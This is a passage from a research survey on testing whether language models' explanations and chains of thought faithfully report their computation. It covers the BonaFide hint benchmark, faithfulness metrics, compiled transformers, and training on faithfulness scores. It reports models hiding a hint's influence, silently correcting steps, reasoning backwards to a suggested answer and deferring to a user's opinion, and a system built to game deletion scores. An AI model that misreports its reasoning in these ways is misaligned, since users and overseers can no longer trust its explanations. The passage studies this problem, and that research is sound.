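Preference weights summarise which options a model chooses, but as with the two addition programs, different mechanisms could produce the same choices. A report of "suction power 70" would be equally accurate whether the model multiplies and adds or copies choices between similar vacuums in its training data.

The behavioural weights are therefore a *functional ground truth*, which specifies how the model's choices depend on its inputs. A *mechanistic ground truth* would also specify the steps the model takes to get from inputs to choices. The functional ground truth is enough to check an explanation that gives only the weights. Checking an explanation that describes steps, such as multiplying and adding, requires the mechanistic ground truth.

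Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They group the work of Plunkett and colleagues with research on describing a model's outputs, and instead train models to describe internal computations. In one task, researchers replace part of the model's internal activity and record whether the output changes, which the explaining model has to predict. In another, the explaining model describes the kind of text that activates a particular internal feature.

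The correct answers in these tasks come from existing interpretability tools, so they are estimates of the mechanism rather than ground truth, and their accuracy depends on the tools. On one measure of how well a description predicts a feature's activity, descriptions from a trained Llama 3.1-8B scored 45.1 out of 100, higher than the reference descriptions, which scored 43.3.

### Transformers built from programs

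Researchers can fix the mechanism by writing it themselves. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer. One of their programs computes, at each position in a string of letters, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the string "xacx", the transformer computes two rows of numbers:

| | x | a | c | x |
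|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this letter an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction of x so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

One layer computes the first row. An attention head, which combines information from different positions, averages that row to produce the second. The researchers know where the model stores each number and which component uses it.

Even with this much knowledge, a benchmark would need a definition of an important letter before it could identify the right highlight. For the last position in "xacx", a highlight could mark only the two x's, since the program counts those, or all four letters, since deleting "a" also changes the fraction, from 1/2 to 2/3.

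Compiled transformers also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and each quantity has its own reserved space, while trained models often store several quantities in the same space. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to carry out known programs, most of them written for Tracr.

Gupta and colleagues' training method swaps internal activity between two inputs. Suppose the intended program multiplies *x* by 3 and then adds 2, so an input of 1 gives 5. If researchers replace the result of the multiplication with the one for an input of 4, the output should become 14. An earlier version of the method trained models only to pass this kind of test. Gupta and colleagues found that components with no intended role in the program could still affect the output, even when the model passed and its answers were correct.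 They therefore also required that swapping the activity of any such component leave the output unchanged. They trained each model until it met both requirements on all the validation examples.

Researchers have used these models to compare methods for finding *circuits*, the sets of components that carry out a task. A method called ACDC clearly outperformed node subnetwork probing (*p* ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison without known circuits had been much less decisive. The ground truth is limited because it specifies which component carries out each step but not how the component does so internally, and because components outside the circuit may behave differently on inputs unlike those in training.

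Neither set of models can be used to test free-text explanations that a model writes about itself. A transformer that reads strings of x's and outputs fractions cannot write a description of what it does. Others could describe it, but Gupta and colleagues say InterpBench is unsuitable for evaluating natural-language descriptions. DFKI notes that a person could easily check such a description against a known mechanism, but automating the check would be difficult.

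### A small model that writes its steps

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers to write a chain of thought in arithmetic. A typical chain is:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so −1 becomes 96. After writing the middle step, the model can get the answer in two ways. In *stepwise* reasoning, it calculates 18 − 19 from the text it has written. In *skip-step* reasoning, it works from the original question without using that text. Both can produce the same correct chain, so a reader cannot tell from the chain which one the model used.

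Wang and colleagues distinguish stepwise models from skip-step models by changing the middle step. If they replace 18 with 30, a stepwise model answers 11, but a skip-step model still answers 96.

Errors in the training data affected which kind of reasoning the model learned. When 10% of the middle steps and 1% of the questions contained errors, the model first learned to use the middle step and later learned to ignore it, since the question was more reliable. When the researchers swapped the two error rates, the model did not later learn to ignore the step.

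This gives researchers chains with the same text but different causes, which would be a hard test for judges that only read the text. It would not be an independent test of corruption metrics, because the labels come from a corruption test. The labels also don't fully identify the mechanism. A skip-step model might still compute 18 internally, and its written step would then be a true report.

### From small models to large ones

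The models with the best-understood computations are tiny. Wang and colleagues' default model has three layers, and they warn against applying their conclusions to large language models without further tests. Lindner and colleagues respond to the objection that their compiled models are unrealistic by arguing that training could in principle produce similar weights. Gupta and colleagues show that their models' weights look much more like those of ordinary trained transformers, and that removing components affects both kinds of model in similar ways. But those ordinary transformers were also small, so the comparison addresses the objection about artificial weights but not the one about size.

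Model size matters for self-reports. Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to choose correctly, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models correlated negatively with their choices, which the researchers cannot fully explain. Testing only the 8-billion-parameter model would therefore have wrongly suggested that the 32-billion-parameter model could not report its preferences accurately.

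Bastings and colleagues accept that their rankings may not hold for other models, but say researchers can repeat the procedure on any model they want to study. Plunkett and colleagues' work with GPT-4o shows that it is practical to train rules into a commercial model. However, the known reasons apply to a retrained copy following an invented rule. A highlight method that finds #1, or a model that can report how much Bourne dislikes noise, may still do badly at identifying the reasons behind the original model's everyday answers.

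## Tasks whose answers reveal the computation

Researchers can control the reason for a model's answers by training a rule into it, but this changes the model. They can avoid changing it by choosing questions where a particular answer could only come from a particular computation. When the model gives that answer, they infer what it computed and check whether its chain of thought reports that computation.

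*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) uses this principle to build BonaFide, a benchmark whose labels are meant for testing faithfulness metrics.

### From the answer back to the computation

A geometry problem shows how an answer can reveal the computation behind it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. The longest side is √(5² + 12²), or 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. In the paper's example of a silent correction, a model wrongly calculates the longest side as 16 cm, then adds 13 cm to the other two sides without noting the change.

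If the model had used its own figure of 16, it would have answered 33. It answered 30, so it did not use the written calculation of 16 in the sum. Anyone can check this with arithmetic, without judging whether the reasoning sounds sincere.

An answer of 30 is good evidence that the model used 13, but poor evidence that it applied Pythagoras' theorem. The numbers 5, 12 and 13 are a well-known set of sides for a right triangle, so the model may have recalled the 13 without squaring anything.

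### BonaFide's tasks and labels

BonaFide contains 3,066 labelled chains of thought from ten models on 13 tasks. An automatic pipeline produces the labels, and the benchmark tests metrics separately on whole chains and on individual steps. The project's Hugging Face page lists a public leaderboard for metrics and an extended dataset of about 19,500 rows.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* explains the benchmark's *diversionary* setting, which resembles the cue tests described earlier. Each question comes with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The hint takes one of six forms, including metadata, an error message and a security audit. The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) and DDXPlus (medical diagnosis cases).

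The benchmark keeps only chains whose final answer follows the hint. A chain is faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint or attributes the answer to an invented source.

The triangle example can show how a question leads to a label. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false line to the prompt, stating that the three sides add up to 32 cm.

| Stage | Triangle example |
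|---|---|
| Question | What is the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm? |
| Hint | The sides add up to 32 cm |
| Chain of thought | Calculates the third side as 13 cm, then writes that the sides total 32 cm |
| Output | 32 cm |
| Inferred computation | The model took 32 from the hint, since the sides total 30 |
| Label for the final step | Unfaithful, because it presents a copied number as a sum |
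| Label for the steps that find 13 | None, because the answer does not depend on them |
| Label for the whole chain | Unfaithful, because it never mentions the hint |

The whole-chain label follows BonaFide's rule, and the step labels apply the same reasoning to individual steps. The model may have calculated 13 before copying 32, or it may have written those steps without doing the calculation. The output would be 32 in both cases. One missing influence is enough to label the chain, but a step can be labelled only if the output would have been different without it.

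The hint has to point to a wrong answer. If it had given the correct total of 30, the model could have reached 30 from the hint or from the geometry, and its answer would not show which one it had used.

Evidence from inside a model supports this kind of inference in at least one case. Barez and colleagues describe a tracing study in which the prompt included a trigonometry problem and a suggested answer of 4. The model wrote a derivation that used the value 0.8 to reach 4. The tracing showed that the model had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would produce the suggested answer.

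The rule for unfaithful chains covers both incomplete explanations, which leave out the hint, and false ones, which credit an invented source. The earlier objection to counting incomplete explanations as unfaithful therefore applies to some of BonaFide's labels. The objection is weaker when the answer is wrong and the model has no real grounds for it, because the reasons in the chain probably would not have led to that answer without the hint.

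### How the metrics scored

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that most metrics performed close to chance. The best metric for whole chains had an AUROC of 0.70, and a different metric did best on individual steps, with 0.59. Doing well in one setting did not carry over to the other.

Many metrics were strongly biased toward one verdict, did worse on longer chains, and took a lot of compute to run. Corruption tests can be expected to do somewhat worse on longer chains, because a longer chain has more places from which the model can recover a missing fact.

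Flagging every chain as unfaithful would give an especially high F1 on the hint tasks. *Verbalising Model's Computation* used 1,016 diversionary chains, of which 889 were unfaithful, so flagging them all would give an F1 of 0.93 but an AUROC of only 0.5.

Wrong labels would pull a good metric's AUROC towards 0.5, as failed edits do for diagnosticity. If the errors are unrelated to the metric's scores, their effect is:

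measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − *a* − *b*)

Here *a* is the share of chains labelled unfaithful that are really faithful, and *b* is the share labelled faithful that are really unfaithful. A perfect metric would score 0.70 only if *a* and *b* added up to 0.6, for example if 30% of the labels in each group were wrong. A metric with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.70 if about 17% of the labels in each group were wrong. Occasional random errors therefore cannot explain why so many metrics scored near chance. Systematic errors could lower scores more, as could a mismatch between what a metric measures and what the labels record.

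Early answering shows how such a mismatch can arise. Suppose one chain reads "The metadata gives B, so I'll answer B", and another invents a medical argument for B. Under BonaFide's rule, the first chain is faithful and the second is unfaithful. But the hint may settle the answer from the start in both cases, so cutting either chain short would leave the answer at B, and early answering would give the two chains similar scores. A poor result on these tasks shows that the test can't detect an omitted hint, but Lanham and colleagues designed it to find a different fault.

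### Newer scores on the hint tasks

*Verbalising Model's Computation* introduces VERITAS, a classifier that tracks how a model's internal activity develops over a chain. The table gives AUROCs for VERITAS and several other methods on the 1,016 diversionary chains, with one column for each model used to read the chains. These scores cover only part of BonaFide, so they cannot be compared with the 0.70 for the whole benchmark.

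| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.528 | 0.530 |
| Perplexity | 0.582 | 0.450 |
| Answer tracing | 0.683 | 0.637 |
| Information gain | 0.847 | 0.817 |
| Probe on the last word | 0.867 | 0.820 |
| Probe averaged over the chain | 0.898 | 0.769 |
| VERITAS | 0.883 | 0.842 |

VERITAS and the probes have an advantage over the other methods because they were trained on labelled BonaFide chains. The evaluation never split chains for the same question between training and test data, so none of these methods was tested on a question it had trained on. But they could still learn how chains typically acknowledge each of the six kinds of hint.

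The high scores also do not show that the probes detected hidden reasoning in the models that wrote the chains. Ten models wrote them, but the researchers gave the finished text to Qwen or Llama and recorded that model's activity as it read. If another model wrote the chain, the recorded activity can only reflect the prompt and the written reasoning, not the writer's private computation.

The reader may only detect whether the chain mentions the hint. The internal features that contributed most to one part of VERITAS included some associated with the words "text", "provided" and "statement". The researchers interpret these features as signs that a faithful chain stays grounded in the task. But the same words are also natural for describing information supplied in the prompt, so the features could be signs that the chain acknowledges the hint.

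Information gain may have succeeded for a similar reason, since a chain that repeats the hint is easier to predict when the question includes the hint. The comparison does not include a classifier trained only on the words of each chain, which would show how much these methods gain from using probabilities or internal activity.

Detecting an acknowledgement is still useful, and not all models do it well. The researchers asked Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B to judge whether the chain explicitly disclosed the hint's influence. This instruction was close to the rule used to assign the labels, but the judges' balanced accuracy was only 0.581 and 0.425, respectively. Stronger judges might do much better.

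### Could the answer have come another way?

BonaFide's labels depend on the observed answer having required the inferred computation. A lucky or mistaken guess can produce the same answer without it. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer to 60% of questions with the hint and to 5% without it, because the hinted answer is a common mistake. If the hint does not affect those original mistakes, it did not cause about 5 in every 60 hinted answers, or 8%. A chain that leaves out the hint in one of these cases could be faithful.

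Open-ended questions reduce this risk, as they do in other cue tests, because a model is unlikely to guess the exact false name or date that a hint gives for an obscure fact.

Parallel computation is harder to rule out. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that try to solve a problem directly from the question while also following the written steps, then combine the two results in later layers. In the triangle problem without a hint, a model might write 13, calculate a perimeter of 30 from it, and also recall 30 from a similar problem. The written calculation would accurately report something the model did, even if the recalled answer had more influence on the output.

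Whether such a chain is faithful depends on the definition. *SIFT* (2026) defines ground-truth faithfulness as whether the computation described in the chain causally produced the answer, which is stricter than requiring only that the computation took place. *SIFT* also treats both constructed and expert labels as approximations of the ground truth. On this view, BonaFide's labels are approximations too, though the best of them depend on what the model did rather than on how convincing its reasoning sounds.

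The risk that a model reaches its answer without using its written reasoning varies with the task. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that, on MMLU exam questions, researchers could read information about a model's answer from its internal activity well before the model committed to an answer in its text. When they forced the model to answer early, it often gave the same answer as it did after finishing its reasoning. The model may therefore have written much of its reasoning after it had decided.

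By contrast, when Garcia interrupted Qwen 2.5-3B's arithmetic, the model had the right answer after its first written step in only 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved. The models differed as well as the tasks, so arithmetic may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that multi-step calculations are better than exam questions for finding written steps that the model needs.

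*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task, so a benchmark made only of tasks that require written work might contain few unfaithful chains. The hint tasks have the opposite imbalance, since a model can follow a hint without doing the work, and 87.5% of the diversionary chains are unfaithful. If researchers pool both kinds of task, a metric could score well by detecting which task a chain came from instead of whether the chain is unfaithful. Comparing chains within each task would prevent this.

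### Limits on silent computation

The structure of a model could provide stronger evidence that it needed its written steps. A transformer can do many calculations in parallel, but it processes each word through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in sequence, with each depending on the result of the last. A longer sequence of calculations has to pass some intermediate results through the text.

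*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this into a measurable limit. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest computation that a model can perform without interpretable intermediate steps such as a chain of thought. The paper gives upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and was released with a tool that calculates them for other neural networks.

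If a task required more dependent steps than the upper bound allows, a model that solved it by calculation could not have done all the work silently. This would rule out some of the alternative routes to an answer that can make output-based labels unreliable. The model could still remember the answer, which takes far fewer steps, so the questions would also have to be new to it.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) develops a related measure that can be calculated before a model is trained. Ordinary changes such as prompting or reinforcement learning do not affect it, and it has grown slowly across open-weight models in recent years. Tasks long enough to exceed the limit might therefore remain useful for several generations of models if the architecture does not change much.

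These limits are less helpful for short tasks. A model may not use all the depth available to it, so it might solve a problem below the upper bound either silently or in writing. Even above the bound, the text might carry the necessary information in a form that people cannot understand. *Opening the Black Box* describes experiments in which models solved complex tasks while producing only dots, although Lanham and colleagues found that this did not help the model they tested.

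### Highlights and conflicting documents

Output-based labels can also test highlight explanations. Sun describes a framework that gives a model information conflicting with what it learned in training. In one example, the model's stored answer is "Havana", but the prompt contains a passage that supports "Accra". If the model answers "Accra", it almost certainly used the passage, so a good explanation should highlight that passage.

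Another version includes two conflicting passages, one that supports "Philadelphia" and one that supports "Cleveland". When the model answers "Cleveland", a highlight method fails if it gives most weight to the passage that supports "Philadelphia". The framework also checks whether the method finds the exact words that supplied the answer, and whether the highlight helps predict which source the model used.

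Sun and colleagues tested four highlight methods on five models and four datasets. Gradient-based methods were poor at identifying the source. Their own method, MechLight, which uses signals from attention heads associated with the use of context, performed best in most cases. All four methods were sensitive to passage length and to the position of the relevant information.

Some highlights that had scored well on faithfulness metrics did badly on this test. This is useful evidence against relying on deletion scores alone, because the test's labels come from the model's choice between sources. The labels show less about why the model made that choice. It may have chosen the Cleveland passage because that passage came last or sounded more authoritative, but a highlight that marks only "Cleveland" would still pass.

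### Labels tied to particular tasks

Sun objects that BonaFide's definition of faithfulness depends on the tasks used to construct its labels. Results may not carry over to other tasks, models or kinds of explanation. Sun also doubts that a model necessarily has one reasoning path that a single correct text could describe. If several internal processes contribute to an answer, a benchmark may be able to check an explanation against one of them without having a complete answer key.

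The objection matters more for a metric that passes than for one that fails. A metric might do well on BonaFide by detecting references to hints and still be useless when the hidden influence is a bias from training. But a metric offered as a general measure of faithfulness should work when the reason for a model's answer is unusually clear. Repeated failures across 13 tasks and ten models are therefore strong evidence against using it as a general measure, even if those tasks do not represent everyday use.

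The title *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* is broader than the results support. A metric that misses omitted hints might reliably detect another fault, such as a written step that has no effect on the answer. Sun recommends working out what each metric measures and where it fails, instead of looking for one universal score. BonaFide can help with this if researchers report results for each task separately. Switching to metrics that do not depend on a task is not enough. The metrics in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* are "task-agnostic", but the researchers still needed a particular comparison between two models to validate them.

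Cases in which different computations lead to the same answer are the hardest to cover. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 is unfaithful, but carrying the 1 would also produce its answer of 95. Barez and colleagues classify this as a *latent shortcut* and note that detecting one requires access to the model's internal computation, because the written reasoning can be entirely coherent. An output-based benchmark therefore cannot label such a chain as faithful or unfaithful.

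## Agreement between measures, and training against them

Researchers can check whether faithfulness metrics agree even when nobody knows which explanations are faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, ran the common tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table shows the percentage of explanations that each test classed as faithful on e-SNLI, the set of sentence pairs, for four of the models.

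| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | Falcon 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word insertion | 65 | 52 | 12 | 58 |
| Cue | 1 | 38 | 1 | 100 |
| Early answering | 53 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | 57 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Added mistakes | 58 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 47 | 71 | 99 | 100 |

For Llama 2 7B, the results range from 1% to 65%, which is far too wide to be due to chance. Some of the disagreement comes from how the tests define a pass. Falcon 7B and GPT-2 pass the paraphrase test nearly every time and fail the other three corruption tests nearly every time. A model whose answers didn't depend on its chain of thought would produce this pattern, because the paraphrase test counts an unchanged answer as a pass and the other three count it as a failure.

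### Self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. Each checks whether a model's outputs fit together when it is given a specially designed input, a property they call *self-consistency*. Because one part of a model could produce the answer while a separate part writes a matching explanation, they consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

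Some faithfulness tests check for more than agreement. A corruption test changes the reasoning text and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the text can affect the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) separates this kind of evidence from agreement alone, using models that write an intermediate result from which a fixed rule gives the decision. Its weaker score counts the decisions that agree with the written result, although the model may have reached them by a shortcut from the question. Its stronger score also requires the decision to follow the rule after researchers change the intermediate result.

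The claim that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness may also be too strong, because a truthful chain of reasoning with redundant steps, like the one about whether 30 is prime, can fail a corruption test.

### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, checks whether the same input words influenced the answer and the explanation. It has four steps:

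1. Estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer. This is the word's *Shapley value*, the average change in the answer's probability when the word is added to different subsets of the other words.
2. Rescale the contributions so that their sizes add up to 1.
3. Do the same for each word of the explanation, and average the results.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional and can fall to −1.

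An input of *p* words has 2^*p* subsets, so the method samples only 2*p* + 1 of them. It still takes about four minutes per example.

Suppose a model rejects a loan application mainly because of the postcode. The table gives invented contributions for the answer and for three possible explanations.

| Output | Income | Debts | Postcode | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: "Rejected" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | – |
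| "The income was too low for these debts" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| "The postcode decided it" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| "The postcode played no part" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.99 |

CC-SHAP correctly gives a low score to the explanation that omits the postcode. But the last explanation, which is false, scores as high as the true one because the model needs the postcode to write either sentence. CC-SHAP compares the inputs that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation, but doesn't check whether the explanation describes their role correctly. Claude's false account of carrying the 1 could also score well, since both the account and the answer depend on 36 and 59.

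The self-consistency objection therefore applies to CC-SHAP too. Parcalabescu and Frank accept this, but argue that CC-SHAP comes closer to the model's inner workings than earlier tests. That advantage is limited, because Shapley values are calculated from the model's output probabilities, not its internal computation. Parcalabescu and Frank also say that CC-SHAP has the advantage of needing no edited inputs. But estimating Shapley values requires running the model with some words masked, so the off-distribution objection still applies.

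Tests with constructed labels give little support for CC-SHAP either. On the edited-fact tasks with usable labels, Zaman and Srivastava found that CC-SHAP did at best modestly better than guessing.

### Rankings on three benchmarks

Meta-evaluations do not settle such disagreements, because they also rank the metrics differently. The table ranks metrics that appear in at least two of the three benchmarks covered earlier. Each metric is ranked only against the others in the table, because the benchmarks use different scales.

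| Metric | FaithCoT-Bench (expert labels) | Causal Diagnosticity (edited facts) | BonaFide (hint tasks only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added mistakes | 1 | 2 | – |
| Answer tracing | 2 | – | 2 |
| Early answering | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 3 | – |
| Information gain | 5 | – | 1 |
| Perplexity | 6 | – | 4 |

The FaithCoT-Bench ranks use average F1 across Llama and Qwen, the two models with scores for all six metrics. The Causal Diagnosticity ranks exclude the analogy task, which is unreliable. The BonaFide ranks average the results from two models that read the chains. Early answering and perplexity swap places depending on which model reads the chains.

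Information gain, which measures how much the question helps to predict the chain, has the largest reversal. On BonaFide's hint tasks, it is probably high for chains that repeat the hint, and the labels usually count those chains as faithful. FaithCoT-Bench's experts looked for signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps, but a chain can skip steps and still depend heavily on the question.

Added mistakes and early answering also swap ranks, but this reversal is less secure because it depends on FaithCoT-Bench's algebra problems. Added mistakes did especially well on these, with an F1 of 0.67 for Llama and 0.59 for Qwen. Shen and colleagues suggest that each step in such problems depends closely on the one before, so a mistake is more likely to affect the answer. On the other three sets of questions, early answering is slightly ahead, with an average F1 across all four models of 0.44, against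 0.42 for added mistakes.

Early answering may also have an advantage on the edited-fact pairs. The first third of "No, Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" ends before the word "researcher", so the shortened versions of the two explanations in the pair are almost identical. When the model's confidence after the cut is subtracted, the ranking still depends mostly on its confidence with each full explanation, as it does when a single "..." replaces both.

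Model judges performed best on FaithCoT-Bench but did poorly on BonaFide's hint tasks, perhaps partly because BonaFide used small models as judges. The benchmarks' labels may also matter, since a judge that looks for weak arguments is unlikely to flag a fluent argument that leaves out a hint.

### One proxy as the test of another

Some researchers validate a new metric against an established proxy instead of constructed labels. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* shows how this can fail. It evaluates whether a chain of thought is *sufficient* (it contains enough information to determine the answer), *complete* (the prompt adds no further information), and *necessary* (the answer depends on it).

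The researchers tested measures of these properties on two models, using science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Their outside criterion was whether the chain acknowledged the hint's influence, as judged by four frontier models. Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so they expected a good measure to favour Qwen. Their entropy-based and gradient-based measures did, but a measure of necessity called KL-Nec favoured DeepSeek:

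KL-Nec = *D*<sub>KL</sub>( *p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *P*) )

Here *P* is the prompt, *C* the chain, and *A* the answer, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart two probability distributions are. KL-Nec is high when hiding the chain greatly changes the probabilities of the possible answers. The researchers conclude that KL-Nec alone is an unreliable measure of faithfulness.

But KL-Nec may have worked correctly. A model that writes "The hint gives B, so I'll choose B" could also choose B from the hint alone, so hiding its chain should change little. Acknowledging a hint is evidence of completeness, and the paper describes the three properties as logically independent, so a correct measure of necessity can disagree with the criterion.

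This comparison gives only limited support to the measures that favoured Qwen. With two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness has an even chance of ranking them in the expected order. The differences are statistically significant, but they could also have been caused by the models' different sizes or training.

### Raising a score without improving the explanation

Training a model to score well on a metric is a harder test, because the model may find ways to raise the score that have nothing to do with faithfulness. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, demonstrated the danger with ERASER's deletion scores. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.)

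They added a detector to an existing model to identify whether an input was ordinary text, a highlight alone, or text with its highlight removed. For ordinary text, the system used the original model, so its predictions and highlights stayed the same. When the highlight was missing, the system set its confidence in the original answer to 0, which gives the highest possible comprehensiveness. When the input was only the highlight, it set that confidence to 1.

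On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention highlights rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the trick. Such a system would have to be built deliberately, but it shows that a model can get a high deletion score through its behaviour on damaged text alone.

### Training on one metric at a time

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested whether training on one metric improves scores on others. Their method, FaithMATE, has four steps:

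1. Sample 40 chains of thought for each question.
2. Score them with one metric and select the highest and lowest.
3. Train the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.
4. Score the trained model's chains on every metric and compare them with the original model's scores.

Sun and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on school science questions (OpenBookQA) and logic questions (LogiQA). The training metrics were the four corruption tests, which alter the text, and a version of FUR, which alters the weights. This version measures the share of steps that change the answer when unlearned. CC-SHAP was too slow for training, so they used it only for evaluation.

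| Trained on | Scored on | Scores that rose |
|---|---|---|
| A corruption test | The other corruption tests | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| A corruption test | Unlearning | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Unlearning | Corruption tests and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 (85%) |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the relationship is positive but asymmetric, and that unlearning is the more reliable training target. The evidence for the asymmetry is weak. The 55 comparisons leave out Llama trained by imitation on LogiQA, where four of the five scores fell, but the 48 comparisons in the opposite direction include the same model and training method. Adding the missing case gives 48 of 60, or 80%, slightly below the 83% in the opposite direction.

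A different comparison gives their recommendation some support. With the missing case included, training on unlearning raised 75% of the corruption scores, while training on a different corruption test raised 67%. But many of these comparisons share a model and a dataset, so they are not independent evidence.

The gains also varied in size. On OpenBookQA, training directly on unlearning increased the share of steps that affected the answer by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for training on the filler test and 1.0 for training on added mistakes.

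Some metrics conflicted. Training on added mistakes worsened the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this happens because a model scores well on the paraphrase test by keeping its answer, but on the other corruption tests by changing it. A model that learns to respond more strongly to its reasoning text may also respond to harmless rewording.

Training can also raise all four corruption scores together by raising the model's confidence given the intact chain, because each score depends partly on that confidence. Accuracy on OpenBookQA improved by 1 to 20 percentage points in every training run, so the training changed more than how the models reported their reasoning.

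One of Sun and colleagues' examples shows what the metrics rewarded. Before training, Qwen answered that decaying vegetation helps gas-powered motors operate, although its chain of thought said that petrol was not specifically related to decaying vegetation. After training, the chain explained that decaying vegetation forms the fossil fuels from which petrol comes. The new chain supports the answer better, which could make it more faithful or only more plausible.

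A more worrying case is a question about plant growth, where the chain of thought gave much the same reasons for choosing "an uptick in the number of leaves" before and after training, but its added-mistakes score rose from 0.01 to 0.99. It was one of eight cases with large gains only on that test. All eight chains had contained redundant explanation, and training shortened them from an average of 899 characters to 730. Removing redundant text seems to have raised the score, even though that text may have accurately described the model's reasoning.

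Sun and colleagues show which scores tend to rise together, but they do not claim that their experiments validate any of the metrics. The scores could rise together because the metrics share a flaw or because the explanations became more faithful.

### Training explanations to predict behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use simulatability as the training target. A simulator reads the model's chain of thought and predicts the model's answer to a changed question. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites the chain, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful chains more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

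In one set of experiments, the original question contains a cue and the changed version does not. The simulator therefore has to work out from the chain whether the cue affected the answer. Hase and Potts score it with the *G-mean*:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate))

If every chain attributed its answer to the cue, recall would be perfect but the G-mean would be 0, because every unaffected answer would count as a false alarm. Training raised the G-mean for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by 31 to 48 percentage points on four datasets. On sentence pairs, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. A simulator given only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the chains.

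The gains were much smaller when a language model wrote the changed questions, for example by asking about a different mixture or replacing "most" with "least". The benefit of reading the chain rose from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points on sentence pairs, and from 1.5 to 3 points on one set of ethics questions. On another ethics set and on legal questions, predictions improved only because the model's answers became easier to predict without the chain.

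The improvement extended to new cues in favour of an option, but much less to cues against one, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour and from 53% to 57% on cues against. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between cues and the model-written questions. The models seem to have learned to report a particular kind of influence rather than to describe their reasoning more faithfully in general.

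Even where the training worked, it may have changed the model's reasoning as well as its reports. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her without mentioning her opinion as a reason. After training, it wrote that most people would consider it unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response to match her view.

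The model may have already deferred to the user before training and then learned to write that it does so. Or it may have learned a new procedure in which it forms its own view, writes that it will defer and then follows that sentence. The simulator would predict correctly in both cases, and both chains could be faithful to the trained model, but only the first would reveal how the original model reached its answer. Deleting the sentence about deferring would help distinguish the two cases, since a change of answer would suggest that the trained model now relies on writing it.

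## What a sound benchmark must satisfy

The faults in the benchmarks described so far suggest nine requirements, some for building the cases and others for comparing and reporting the results.

### Nine requirements

1. Researchers should state what each label claims about the model. Papers use "faithfulness" both for whether the answer depends on the chain of thought and for whether the chain mentions a cue. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* is clearer, requiring the prompt to influence the answer only through the written reasoning.
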